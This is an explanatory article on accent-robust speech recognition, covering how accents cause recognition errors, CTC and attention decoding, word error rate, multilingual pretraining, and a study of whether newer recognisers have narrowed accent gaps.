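# Accent-robust speech recognition: how far pretraining and fine-tuning carry over to unseen accents

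## Accents, speech recognisers and how errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, captioning services and voice assistants depend on it. A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and it makes more errors on speakers whose accents are rare in those recordings. Accent-robust speech recognition aims to remove these extra errors. Its methods include training on many languages before the target one, further training on accented recordings, and small add-on networks for particular accents. Nobody can collect transcribed speech for every accent, so a lot of the research concerns whether gains on the accents in the training data carry over to other accents.

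### Accent, dialect and vocabulary

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, shaped by a speaker's region, community or first language. A dialect differs from the standard in words and grammar as well as pronunciation. *Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for classifying dialects, gives the example that Americans say "elevator" where the British say "lift", a difference in vocabulary that would also appear in writing. Speakers of Sichuan Mandarin, by contrast, typically pronounce the consonant spelled "zh" as "z", which changes the sound of a word but not the word itself.

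Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues point out in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* that everyone has an accent, including the people whom speech recognisers transcribe best. Researchers distinguish L1 speakers, who are using their first language, from L2 speakers, who learned the language later and often bring sounds from their first language into it. Vocabulary can cause errors in any accent, because a surname or a regional word may be missing from the training transcripts.

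An accent can lead a speech recogniser to output the wrong word, as in these examples from Newcastle, in north-east England. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) used Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, to transcribe interviews with 83 local speakers, and classified 3,005 of its errors by hand. Some Newcastle speakers pronounce the vowel of "like" much as a southerner pronounces the vowel of "lake", and Rev AI transcribed the word as "lake". Others pronounce it as a long "ah", and Rev AI transcribed "bikes" as "backs". Consonants also cause errors. In an earlier study of the city, *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) traced the output "skiing" to a speaker who had closed the throat while saying the "p" of "skipping".

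Pronunciation accounted for 60.8% of the 3,005 errors that Serditova and Tang could tie to a feature of the dialect, and vocabulary for 19.6%. Most of the rest involved grammar, or the replacement of a local form by a standard one, such as "my life" for "me life". The count excludes errors due to noise or overlapping talk, so the percentages are not shares of all the recogniser's errors.

A larger rearrangement of vowels, the Southern Vowel Shift, affects much of the American South. It is a chain shift, in which one vowel moves and its neighbours move after it. The vowel of "ride" loses its final glide, so outsiders may hear "rod". The vowel of "name" then drops towards the space this opens, while the vowel of "red" rises. In eastern Tennessee, one of the areas where the shift has gone furthest, speakers drop the glide even before consonants like the "t" of "right".

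Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how a regional accent affects a recogniser. They recorded people from eastern Tennessee reading a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and another short text, the Rainbow Passage, with people from central Pennsylvania as a reference group. They processed the recordings with DARLA, a transcription tool for linguists, and compared the vowels in its output with those in the texts. The error rate was higher for the Tennessee speakers, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors on those speakers' vowels to the Southern Vowel Shift. This figure covers only vowels in read speech.

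DARLA is also an older system, built on hidden Markov models, a statistical method that predates today's neural recognisers. A spot-check with a newer system suggests that the errors persist, according to the notice for the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors Webinar* of 3 December 2026. The spot-check alone is thin evidence, but the Newcastle errors come from a current commercial product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also linked errors to vowel quality in four commercial recognisers tested on speech from the Pacific Northwest. Lai has since looked at interviews with the Tennessee speakers. Those who described adjusting or suppressing their speech still had errors tied mostly to the vowel shift, possibly because people can change the words they notice more easily than their vowels.

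### From audio to text

Speech recognisers usually start by cutting a recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measuring the energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A one-second clip of a Newcastle speaker saying "I like it" becomes about 100 columns of numbers, one per window. Some recognisers skip this step and start from the raw waveform.

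The encoder, a neural network, then turns the columns into vectors, one for each short stretch of sound. Its early layers combine neighbouring columns and commonly advance two columns at a time, which leaves about 50 vectors. Later layers mix information from the whole clip into each vector. Accent causes errors at this stage. If the training recordings came mostly from speakers elsewhere, the vectors for this speaker's "like" will tend to resemble those for "lake".

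The recogniser still has to turn 50 vectors into nine characters (counting spaces), and nobody has marked which vector belongs to which letter. One solution is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training loss that sums over every alignment of audio and text. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains the procedure. For each vector, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra blank symbol, which stands for no letter. An alignment has one symbol per vector. Software turns it into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. If the blank is written as an underscore, `ll_iii_k_e` and `l_i_kk__e` both become "like". The blank also keeps double letters apart, so `so_on` becomes "soon", while `soon` becomes "son".

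For audio X and text Y, CTC defines

p(Y | X) = Σ_A ∏_t p(a_t | X)

where A runs over all alignments that collapse to Y, and a_t is the symbol that alignment A places at step t. Training lowers −log p(Y | X). Even "I like it" has roughly 650 trillion alignments over 50 vectors, so implementations do not list them. They merge any partial alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same step, and carry the summed probability forward.

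In this formula each symbol's probability depends on the audio but not on the other symbols chosen. Hannun gives the example of a recording of someone saying "triple A", which could be transcribed as "triple A" or "AAA". If the first letter is "A", the next should be too, but CTC cannot represent that dependence. CTC recognisers therefore learn little about which words go together, and engineers often add a separate language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. Because the language model is separate, they can swap in a different one when the subject matter changes.

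The other main output method is an attention decoder. It produces the text one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a weight for every encoder vector, takes the weighted average, and combines that average with the text so far to give probabilities for the next token:

p(Y | X) = ∏_u p(y_u | y_1, …, y_{u−1}, X)

Without X, the formula is that of a language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. A decoder trained on transcripts therefore learns common word sequences as well as the link between sound and spelling. This helps with the Newcastle speaker, because "I like" is common in transcripts and "I lake" is rare, so the decoder can output "like" despite the vowel. The same tendency causes errors when people say something that transcripts seldom contain. Rev AI's replacement of "me life" with "my life" looks like such an error, but the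 company does not publish its system's design, so the cause is uncertain.

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has an attention decoder and was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Many research systems have both a CTC output and an attention decoder, sharing one encoder and trained together, as in *Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues, 2023). A third method, the transducer, extends CTC with an additional network that takes account of earlier output (*CR-CTC*, 2024).

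### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate (WER). A scoring program finds the smallest number of word edits that separates the recogniser's output from the correct transcript, and divides by the length of the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Take a ten-word sentence:

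- Correct: "my son would like to ride his bikes after work"
- Output: "and my soon would lake to ride his after work"

The output has two substitutions ("soon" for "son", "lake" for "like"), one deletion ("bikes") and one insertion ("and"). Four errors over ten words give a WER of 40%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions add errors without increasing N. It also treats all words alike, so losing "bikes" counts the same as adding "and". Before scoring, researchers usually strip punctuation and make spellings consistent, since "color" for "colour" would otherwise count as an error.

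Character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters, according to lecture slides from Aalto University. The two vowel errors in the example add 20 points to WER but only about 4 points to CER, because they change two of the sentence's 46 characters. Researchers normally report CER for Mandarin, which is written without spaces between words.

Papers report improvements in WER as absolute or relative reductions. A fall from 20% to 15% is an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points and a relative reduction of 25%, because a quarter of the errors have gone. If the starting WER were 50%, the same 5 points would be a relative reduction of 10%. Relative figures also depend on the system chosen for comparison. Prabhu and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 37% on accents in their training data. The 37% figure matches their result for Scottish speakers, where WER was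 15.5% with a rival method and 9.7% with theirs. Compared with their plain baseline, which had a WER of 13.4%, the improvement is 28%.

The accent gap is the difference in WER, in percentage points, between a reference accent and another accent. In *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, a related study of the Appalachian region, DARLA's WER was 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English, a gap of 12.3 points. Both error rates are very high by present standards, and the gap may not hold for a stronger recogniser.

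### Three kinds of "unseen"

A claim that a recogniser works on "unseen" speech can mean three different things:

- An unseen accent is one absent from the labelled training data, meaning the recordings that come with transcripts. Researchers call a test on such an accent zero-shot.
- An unseen speaker is a person whose voice is absent from the training data, whatever their accent.
- Unseen text is a sentence absent from the training transcripts.

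A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose everyone in a collection reads the same paragraph, and researchers train a recogniser on the Korean and Spanish speakers and test it on the Arabic speakers. The accent and the speakers are new, but the recogniser has already trained on every word of the test. In a leave-one-accent-out test, researchers train on all accents but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each accent. The same overlap occurs every time unless they also split the sentences between training and testing.

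Prabhu and colleagues met all three conditions. They took 14 English accents from Common Voice, a collection recorded by volunteers, trained on five of them and kept the other nine for testing only. No speaker or sentence appears in both the training and the test recordings. Keeping the sentences separate took deliberate care, because many Common Voice volunteers read the same prompts. AfriSpeech-200 (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023), a collection of African-accented English, also keeps each speaker in a single part of the data. Its training part covers 71 accents and its test part 108, so at least 37 of the test accents are unseen.

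### The recurring corpora

A corpus is a collection of recordings with transcripts. Seven names come up repeatedly in research on accented English.

| Corpus | Accents and speakers | Kind of speech |
|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC | L2 speakers with six first languages: Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Vietnamese | Read |
| Common Voice | Volunteers in 133 languages, who report their own accents | Read |
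| MCV-ACCENT | 14 English accents drawn from Common Voice: 5 seen, 9 unseen | Read |
| AfriSpeech-200 | 2,463 speakers with 120 accents, from 13 countries | Read, general and clinical text |
| EdAcc | More than 40 self-described accents and 51 first languages | Conversations between friends, plus one read passage |
| Speech Accent Archive | Speakers with many different accents of English | Read; everyone reads the same "Stella" passage |
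| ALLSSTAR | L1 and L2 speakers | Read and spontaneous |

The type of speech, listed in the last column, affects WER as much as accent does. People reading aloud tend to speak slowly and clearly, and Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of about 1.4% for well-recorded American audiobooks, compared with 5.8% to 11% for telephone conversations. Sanabria and colleagues say that reading can also mask an accent, so they built EdAcc (the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus) from almost 40 hours of video calls. Whisper's WER was 19.7% on EdAcc's test conversations and 2.7% on read American English. Accent alone doesn't explain this 17-point gap, because the two sets of recordings also differ in speaking style and recording conditions.

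## What pretraining on many languages teaches a recogniser about accents

Transcribed recordings of accented speech are scarce, but untranscribed speech is plentiful. Most recent recognisers therefore start from a large network pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of audio or more, often in many languages. Developers then fine-tune the network for a particular task, such as transcribing English, by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset. There are two main kinds of pretraining. Self-supervised pretraining trains the network to predict hidden parts of untranscribed audio. Large-scale supervised pretraining, of which Whisper is the best-known example, uses audio paired with text, mostly from the web.

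### Predicting hidden audio

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, introduced the self-supervised method that the main multilingual encoders use. It works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network converts the raw waveform into about 49 vectors per second, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound.
2. The training program hides about 49% of these vectors, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and puts the same filler vector in every hidden position.
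3. A Transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, processes the sequence and produces a context vector for each position, including the hidden ones.
4. A component called the quantiser takes the original vectors, with nothing hidden, and matches each to a unit from a limited stock. It has two lists of 320 entries and takes one entry from each, so there are at most 102,400 units.
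5. For each hidden position, the network has to pick the true unit out of 101 candidates. The other 100 are decoys, which the program draws at random from other hidden positions in the same recording.

Nobody defines the units in advance. The quantiser's entries change during training along with the rest of the network. For a hidden position t, the contrastive loss is

L_m = −log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t) / κ) / Σ_q̃ exp(sim(c_t, q̃) / κ) ]

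where c_t is the context vector at that position, q_t is the true unit, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature κ, which Baevski and colleagues set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the network gives to the true unit. A network that cannot tell the candidates apart gives it 1/101, for a loss of about 4.6. If the context vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the true unit and 0.2 to each decoy, the probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

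The full training loss is L_m + αL_d, with α = 0.1. The diversity loss, L_d, is lowest when the network uses all the quantiser's entries equally often, so it discourages the network from relying on only a few.

The choice of decoys affects what the network can learn about accents. All the candidates come from one recording, so the voice, microphone and accent do not help to identify the true unit, and the network has to work it out from the surrounding sounds. The loss does not use spelling. If the hidden sound is a Newcastle speaker's vowel in "like", the network can learn that this vowel often occurs between "l" and "k", but not that it belongs to the same word as a southerner's "like".

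Fine-tuning teaches the pretrained model to turn speech into letters. Engineers discard the quantiser, add one layer that gives a probability to each letter, and train with the CTC loss on transcribed speech. This stage can need very little data. Baevski and colleagues pretrained on 53,200 hours of English audiobooks and fine-tuned on ten minutes of transcribed speech, or 48 recordings. With a separate language model, the recogniser had a WER of 4.8% on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard test of read English.

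### From one language to more than a thousand

The same procedure works on audio from many languages at once, with one shared set of units. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition* (Conneau, Baevski and colleagues, 2020) introduced XLSR-53, which was trained this way on 53 languages. Researchers at the same company, now called Meta, later trained larger encoders: XLS-R (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *XLS-R*), MMS (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*) and the encoder in *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table gives the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) for the largest version of each.

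| Encoder | Untranscribed audio (hours) | Languages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 53,200 | English only | 317 million |
| XLSR-53 | 56,000 | 53 | 317 million |
| XLS-R | 436,000 | 128 | 2.2 billion |
| MMS | 491,000 | 1,406 | 965 million |
| Omnilingual ASR | 4.3 million | at least 1,239 | 6.5 billion |

An encoder pretrained on many languages may have trained on very little audio in most of them. XLS-R covers 128 languages, but about 85% of its training audio comes from the European Parliament, in 23 languages. English has 69,493 hours, while 88 of the languages have fewer than 100 hours each. Among the first languages of the speakers in L2-ARCTIC, Spanish has 22,258 hours, while Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Vietnamese together have fewer than 500, about 0.1% of all the training audio.

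To compensate, the developers draw training examples from language l with a probability proportional to (n_l / N)^β, where n_l is the number of hours in that language, N is the total, and β is 0.5. Setting β to 1 would sample languages in proportion to their hours. Applied to the XLS-R totals, the rule would cut the ratio of English to Hindi examples from about 1,070 to 1 to about 33 to 1, though in practice the developers apply it within each source of audio and then again across sources. Rebalancing trains the network on the same 65 hours of Hindi more often but does not add any Hindi speakers.

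### Training on transcribed web audio

Whisper's developers trained its encoder and decoder together to output the text that accompanied 680,000 hours of web audio in 99 languages. They did not use the hidden-audio task. Pratap and colleagues put the non-English part at 117,000 hours, which makes the collection about 83% English. They also estimate that the decoder trained on some 6.8 billion words, enough for it to act partly as a language model.

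Training on transcribed speech can teach a recogniser to disregard accent in a way that predicting hidden audio cannot. If the web audio includes both an Indian speaker and an American saying "water", the two clips have the same transcript, and the loss falls when the network treats the two pronunciations alike. So Whisper's performance on L2 English may be due as much to accented English in its training data as to its other 98 languages. OpenAI has not released the recordings, so outside researchers cannot measure either contribution directly or be sure that any accent is unseen for Whisper.

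Whisper's accuracy also varies across its 99 languages. On 54 languages that both Whisper large-v2 and MMS cover, Pratap and colleagues found an average WER of 44.3% for Whisper and 18.7% for MMS, though Whisper did better on 23 of them.

### Why other languages might help

The shared-sounds hypothesis is that a multilingual encoder represents accented speech better because its training audio included the first languages of L2 speakers, who bring sounds from those languages into their second. Spanish, for example, has one vowel where English distinguishes "ship" from "sheep", so a Spanish speaker may use it in both words. An encoder trained only on American audiobooks will have had few examples of that vowel, while XLS-R was trained on more than 22,000 hours of Spanish. *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bagat, Illina and Vincent, 2025)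 calls Whisper's multilingual training an important feature for L2 speech for this reason, but does not compare Whisper with an English-only model.

Conneau and colleagues found that multilingual encoders reuse the quantiser's units across languages. They counted how often each unit occurred in each language and grouped languages with similar counts. Spanish, Catalan, Italian and Basque formed one group, and English, German and French another. Cantonese shared few units with any other language. The groups did not always follow language families. Pashto and Kurmanji, both Iranian languages, were further apart than their shared ancestry would suggest.

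"Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition" tests whether related languages help more than distant ones. It compares encoders pretrained on five hours of Italian plus 50 hours of one other language, then fine-tuned on one hour of transcribed Italian. The measure is phoneme error rate, which applies the WER formula to speech sounds instead of words. The error rate was 47.6% with no second language, 24.3% with Spanish, 25.4% with German, 27% with English, 27.2% with Russian, 28.1% with Kabyle (a Berber language of Algeria) and 30.6% with Chinese. Another 50 hours of Italian brought it down to 16.8%. The extra hours and the fine-tuning were the same for every second language, so the 6.3-point spread between Spanish and Chinese must come from the choice of language or the recordings that represent it. That spread is much smaller than the 17-point reduction from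 adding even Chinese. If accents work the same way, Spanish audio should help with Spanish-accented English more than Chinese audio does, but the experiment involved only native speech.

Speech synthesis offers some indirect support. *Accent Vector* (2026) fine-tuned XTTS2, a multilingual synthesiser, on speech in another language, such as Hindi or German, while keeping its language setting on English. The synthesiser then produced English with the corresponding accent. For all six accents tested, an accent classifier gave the intended accent a higher probability than it did for the original synthesiser. So recordings of Hindi contain usable information about how Hindi speakers pronounce English, though this experiment doesn't show whether a recogniser benefits from it.

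### Why they might not

Pretraining an encoder on Spanish audio does not teach it how English spells Spanish sounds. Even if the encoder represents the Spanish vowel accurately and distinguishes it from both English vowels, the output layer still has to learn that this vowel can be either the "i" of "ship" or the "ee" of "sheep", depending on the word. If the fine-tuning recordings are all American, they contain no examples of this. A more precise encoder could even make recognition worse by placing the Spanish speaker's "ship" further from the American examples. Masked prediction does teach the network to use context, which should help, but an English-only encoder learns that too.

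Developers also collect audio by language and pay little attention to how people speak a second one. Keren and colleagues define a language as anything with its own code in the international standard ISO 639-3, and in some cases make finer distinctions, such as between two varieties of Romansh. For the recordings they commissioned, they recruited native speakers and asked them to answer in their native language. This is sensible for a project meant to serve speakers of small languages, but it yields no second-language (L2) speech, such as English spoken by Koreans. The commissioned recordings make up only a small part of the pretraining audio, and the rest may contain some L2 speech.

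The new audio for MMS consists of New Testament readings, almost always with one reader per recording, and most of the languages have a single recording. An encoder cannot learn from one reader which features belong to the language and which to the reader. Some languages do have recordings in more than one dialect, such as the western and eastern dialects of Poqomchi', a Mayan language.

The hypothesis also predicts little about L1 accents. The Newcastle vowels and the Southern Vowel Shift come from changes within English, so there is no other first language whose recordings would supply them. A multilingual encoder might have trained on a similar vowel in another language, but only by coincidence.

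Finally, languages must share the capacity of a fixed-size network. Pretraining on many languages helps those with little audio but hurts those with a lot, which Conneau and colleagues call the transfer-interference trade-off. English has the most audio, so it is the most likely to be hurt. After fine-tuning on ten hours of English audiobooks, XLSR-53 had a WER of 14.6%, against 10.6% for an English-only encoder.

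### Comparing English-only and multilingual encoders

A direct test of the hypothesis would pretrain two encoders of the same size on the same number of hours, one on English alone and one on a mixture of languages, then fine-tune both on the same recordings and compare their WER on accented English. If shared sounds matter, the multilingual encoder should also help most with accents whose first languages were well represented in pretraining. For XLS-R, that would mean larger gains for Spanish speakers than for Korean speakers, whose language has only 61 hours in the pretraining data. Each of the following studies meets only some of these conditions.

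Conneau and colleagues pretrained two encoders on 1,350 hours of speech each, one on English alone and the other on English and ten other languages, then fine-tuned both on those ten languages. The average phoneme error rate was 17.9% for the English-only encoder and 13.6% for the multilingual one. The multilingual encoder therefore did better with the same amount of pretraining audio, although that audio included all ten test languages.

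In a second experiment they tested four languages absent from the multilingual pretraining. The multilingual encoder still beat encoders pretrained on each language separately, with an average CER of 22.8% against 29.0%. This time, though, it had been pretrained on far more speech, 650 hours against 30 to 76 for each of the others.

Babu and colleagues controlled for model size when they fine-tuned XLS-R and an English-only wav2vec 2.0 encoder on the same ten hours of LibriSpeech. The recordings labelled "other" in the table are the harder part of the test.

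| Encoder | Parameters | WER, clean | WER, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, English only | 317 million | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| XLS-R | 317 million | 8.3% | 15.4% |
| XLS-R | 965 million | 5.9% | 10.6% |

At equal size, the English-only wav2vec 2.0 was clearly better than the multilingual XLS-R, even though XLS-R's pretraining audio included more hours of English than wav2vec 2.0 had in total. Tripling the size of XLS-R removed most of the difference. Comparing a large multilingual encoder with a small English-only one could therefore make an improvement from size look like a benefit of multilingual pretraining. The test speech was read English, mostly without strong accents, so the result shows that adding languages reduced accuracy on such speech at equal size, but not whether it helps with accented speech.

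Comparing XLS-R and MMS comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of languages. They were pretrained on similar amounts of audio (436,000 and 491,000 hours) with the same model sizes and loss, but MMS covers eleven times as many languages. When Pratap and colleagues fine-tuned both on 61 languages, MMS's average CER was 0.6 to 0.7 points lower. Increasing the model size from 317 million to 965 million parameters lowered CER by about 3 points. MMS also had an advantage because its pretraining data included the fine-tuning audio. On English and Spanish, it was slightly worse than XLS-R.

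Newer encoders follow a similar pattern. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Pre-trained wav2vec2-based Models* (2025) ranks encoders by CER after fine-tuning on each of 16 languages. Each ranking compares English-only encoders, including HuBERT and WavLM, with the best multilingual encoder for that language. The multilingual encoder came first in every language except English, where it came second to the English-only UniSpeech. The rankings cover languages rather than accents, and an accent of English may behave more like English than like a foreign language.

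Li, Manohar and colleagues (2021), in *Accent-Robust Automatic Speech Recognition Using Supervised and Unsupervised Wav2vec Embeddings*, transcribed accented English with a conventional recogniser rather than a pretrained encoder. They gave the recogniser an extra vector, or embedding, describing the speaker's accent. The "supervised" version looked up a vector for the accent's label. The "unsupervised" version took the vector from a wav2vec model pretrained on 25 languages, which needed only the audio. The term "unsupervised" is a little misleading, since the researchers had first fine-tuned that model to classify labelled accents.

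The study held out Argentinian, Egyptian and Filipino English from training. On these unseen accents, the recogniser's WER was 21.2% without any accent vector, 21.0% in the best run with wav2vec vectors and 20.9% in the best run with label vectors. The unseen accents had no trained label vector of their own, so the 0.3-point gain from label vectors is probably noise, and so is the smaller gain from wav2vec vectors. By contrast, adding recordings of 20 non-American accents to the American training data cut WER on those accents from 21.7% to 17.0%. The fine-tuned multilingual model could identify accents fairly well (about 75% accuracy over 21 accents), but passing this information to the recogniser did little for new accents.

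Pretraining the recogniser's own encoder had a much larger effect in *Accented Speech Recognition* (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Google, trained the same recogniser on about 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, varying the pretraining, and tested it on recordings from the Speech Accent Archive, whose speakers have some 200 first languages. WER was 8.2% with no pretraining, 5.4% after pretraining on English audiobooks, and 4.7% after pretraining on YouTube audio.

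Pretraining on the audiobooks removed a third of the errors, although they contain very little of the speakers' first languages, so shared sounds cannot explain most of the benefit of pretraining on this test. The figures also cover few distinct words because the archive uses a single passage. On conversations with African American speakers from three places, YouTube pretraining cut errors by 8% to 19% in relative terms, compared with 43% on the archive. The researchers suggested adding other languages to the pretraining audio to help L2 speakers, but did not test this.

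*An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* (2026) reports results for a multilingual encoder on accented English, where the task is to output speech sounds instead of words. The researchers compared a recogniser built on XEUS, an encoder pretrained on about 4,000 languages, with the same recogniser trained from scratch. XEUS improved results by 2.0% on English and by 5.4% on the multilingual test sets. The smaller gain on English fits the earlier findings, but the comparison measures the effect of pretraining as a whole, so an English-only encoder might have done as well or better.

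Encoder size also has a large effect on accuracy for unseen accents. In *Contrastive Regularization for Accent-Robust ASR*, Thai, Dhruv and colleagues (2026) ran leave-one-accent-out tests on L2-ARCTIC with base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. With ordinary CTC fine-tuning and no language model, WER fell from 18.0% with base wav2vec 2.0 to 10.9% with the large version, and from 15.5% to 12.2% with WavLM. Public checkpoints of large wav2vec 2.0 exist for both 960 and 53,200 hours of pretraining audio, so its gain may come partly from extra hours. Adding a language model reversed the ranking of the two large models, with WavLM at 8.0% and wav2vec 2.0 at 10.0%.

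Error rates from different studies are a poor basis for comparing multilingual and English-only models. Thai and colleagues list a WER of 17.1% on unseen accents for a fully fine-tuned Whisper, taken from Bagat and colleagues, next to 10.0% for their own large wav2vec 2.0. This seven-point difference cannot show whether Whisper's 99 languages helped or hurt, because several other differences could each account for part of it. The Whisper model was the "small" version, with 244 million parameters, and Bagat and colleagues used no external language model. The two systems also differ in their pretraining, output method and fine-tuning schedule. In the wav2vec 2.0 tests, the training speakers had read largely the same sentences as the test speakers, whereas Bagat and colleagues designed their data splits to keep training and test sentences separate.

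## Whether newer pretrained systems have closed the accent gap

Most people use a speech recogniser as released, without adapting it to an accent. Early tests gave some reason to hope that larger systems would close the accent gap without special effort. On the EdAcc conversations, Sanabria and colleagues measured a WER of 36.1% for wav2vec 2.0, 19.7% for Whisper and 18.7% for an unnamed commercial product. Error rates also varied less across L1 accents for Whisper and the commercial product, although all three systems did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian speakers. The Whisper tested was the first version, from 2022, and developers have released many larger systems since.

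In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for progress over time by running 16 systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on the same accented recordings. The oldest is Mozilla's DeepSpeech and the newest is Meta's Omnilingual ASR. The others include three versions of Whisper, MMS, two audio models from Alibaba's Qwen series, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Google's Chirp 3.

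### Sixteen systems on eight datasets

The researchers wanted recordings that the developers had not used as benchmarks. They started with 39 candidate collections, dropped those without accent labels, L1 speakers or usable audio, and kept four: the Speech Accent Archive, L2-ARCTIC, ALLSSTAR and OpenSLR83, which covers British and Irish accents. These make eight datasets, because L2-ARCTIC has a scripted and a spontaneous part and ALLSSTAR has four parts, in which people read from *The Little Prince*, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and two lists of short sentences from a hearing test.

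For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues found the accent with the highest average WER, here written a*, and compared it with a standard accent. The standard is mainstream US English, or southern British English for OpenSLR83. The gap for a system m is

gap(m) = WER(m, a*) − WER(m, standard)

Fairness researchers often look at the worst-served group, because an average over all groups can hide it.

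Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish compared with southern British speakers in OpenSLR83 to 26 points for Vietnamese compared with US speakers reading *The Little Prince*. The researchers computed the rank correlation between release date and gap, which would be −1 if the gap shrank with every release. It was −0.75 for OpenSLR83 and −0.60 for scripted L2-ARCTIC, both statistically significant. The other six datasets showed no significant decline.

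Gaps remained large even where they had shrunk. A Qwen model did best on the Vietnamese speakers in L2-ARCTIC but still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR83, the gap widened again over the most recent releases, and Omnilingual ASR had a gap of 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

### When a newer system does worse

To measure how far systems slip backwards on an accent, Metzger and colleagues define the degradation from an earlier system m_j to a later system m_i as

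d(m_j → m_i) = WER(m_i) − WER(m_j)

They compute it for all 120 pairs of the 16 systems. The mean degradation is the average over only the pairs where the later system is worse.

Suppose four successive systems have WERs of 40%, 25%, 35% and 20% on an accent. The only pair in which the later system is worse is 25% to 35%, so the mean degradation is 10 points. If the same systems have WERs of 10%, 5%, 8% and 4% on US speakers, the mean degradation there is 3 points. The measure leaves out the overall fall in WER for both groups. The increase from the second system to the third was also larger for US speakers in relative terms, at 60% against 40%. A high WER has more room to move in both directions, so accents with high WERs will tend to have a higher mean degradation.

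The table gives the results in percentage points. Nkore is a language of Uganda.

| Dataset | Accent with the highest WER | Its mean degradation | Mean degradation, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
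| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The standard accent had the lower figure on every dataset, and the difference was significant on all but the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. *The Little Prince* had the largest average gap but one of the smallest mean degradations, so error rates for its Vietnamese speakers were high but fairly steady.

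The biggest setbacks came with MMS, which Meta released in May 2023. Its WER for Nkore speakers was 45 points higher than that of Whisper large v2, released five months earlier, on one hearing-test list and 65 points higher on the other. For Korean speakers in the Speech Accent Archive, it was 18 points higher. Omnilingual ASR was also 15.4 points worse than Canary-Qwen on spontaneous speech from Korean speakers and 5.7 points worse than Chirp 3 on Irish speakers. Metzger and colleagues report much smaller changes for US speakers.

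### What developers test before release

Metzger and colleagues think these setbacks on accented speech happen because few developers check for them. Benchmarks for speech recognisers work like regression tests in software, which check that a new version has not broken something that used to work. Even a team that mainly wants to add languages will test on standard read English and notice if the result is much worse than before.

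The researchers counted 61 evaluations on test sets in the technical reports for the 16 systems. Only 12 used a set meant to cover a variety of English accents. The reports on WavLM, MMS and Omnilingual ASR had none of these, while Whisper's had four among its 14 evaluations. The count is a little strict, since Whisper's developers also tested on CORAAL, a corpus of African American speech that is missing from the researchers' list of accent benchmarks.

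An average score on a test set that includes accented speech may hide high error rates on particular accents. The MMS paper reports results on Common Voice as a whole. Accented English is a small part of that dataset's English recordings, and English is only one of its languages, so even a large rise in errors on Nigerian English, for example, would barely change the average.

The audit covers only what the companies published, and they may run other tests privately. It also can't show that the missing tests caused the setbacks. Still, MMS and Omnilingual ASR, the two systems with the most striking setbacks, are among the three whose reports had no accent evaluation.

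### Weak points in the comparison

Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results inflates the gap. ALLSSTAR has 102 L2 speakers with 21 first languages, or about five per language. If one of the five reads haltingly or has a poor recording, the WER for that accent goes up, so the accent that comes out worst probably does so partly by chance. The 26-point gap on *The Little Prince* is therefore weak evidence about the typical L2 speaker. One system's failure can also affect which accent comes out worst, since a 65-point jump in its WER raises the average over 16 systems by about 4 points.

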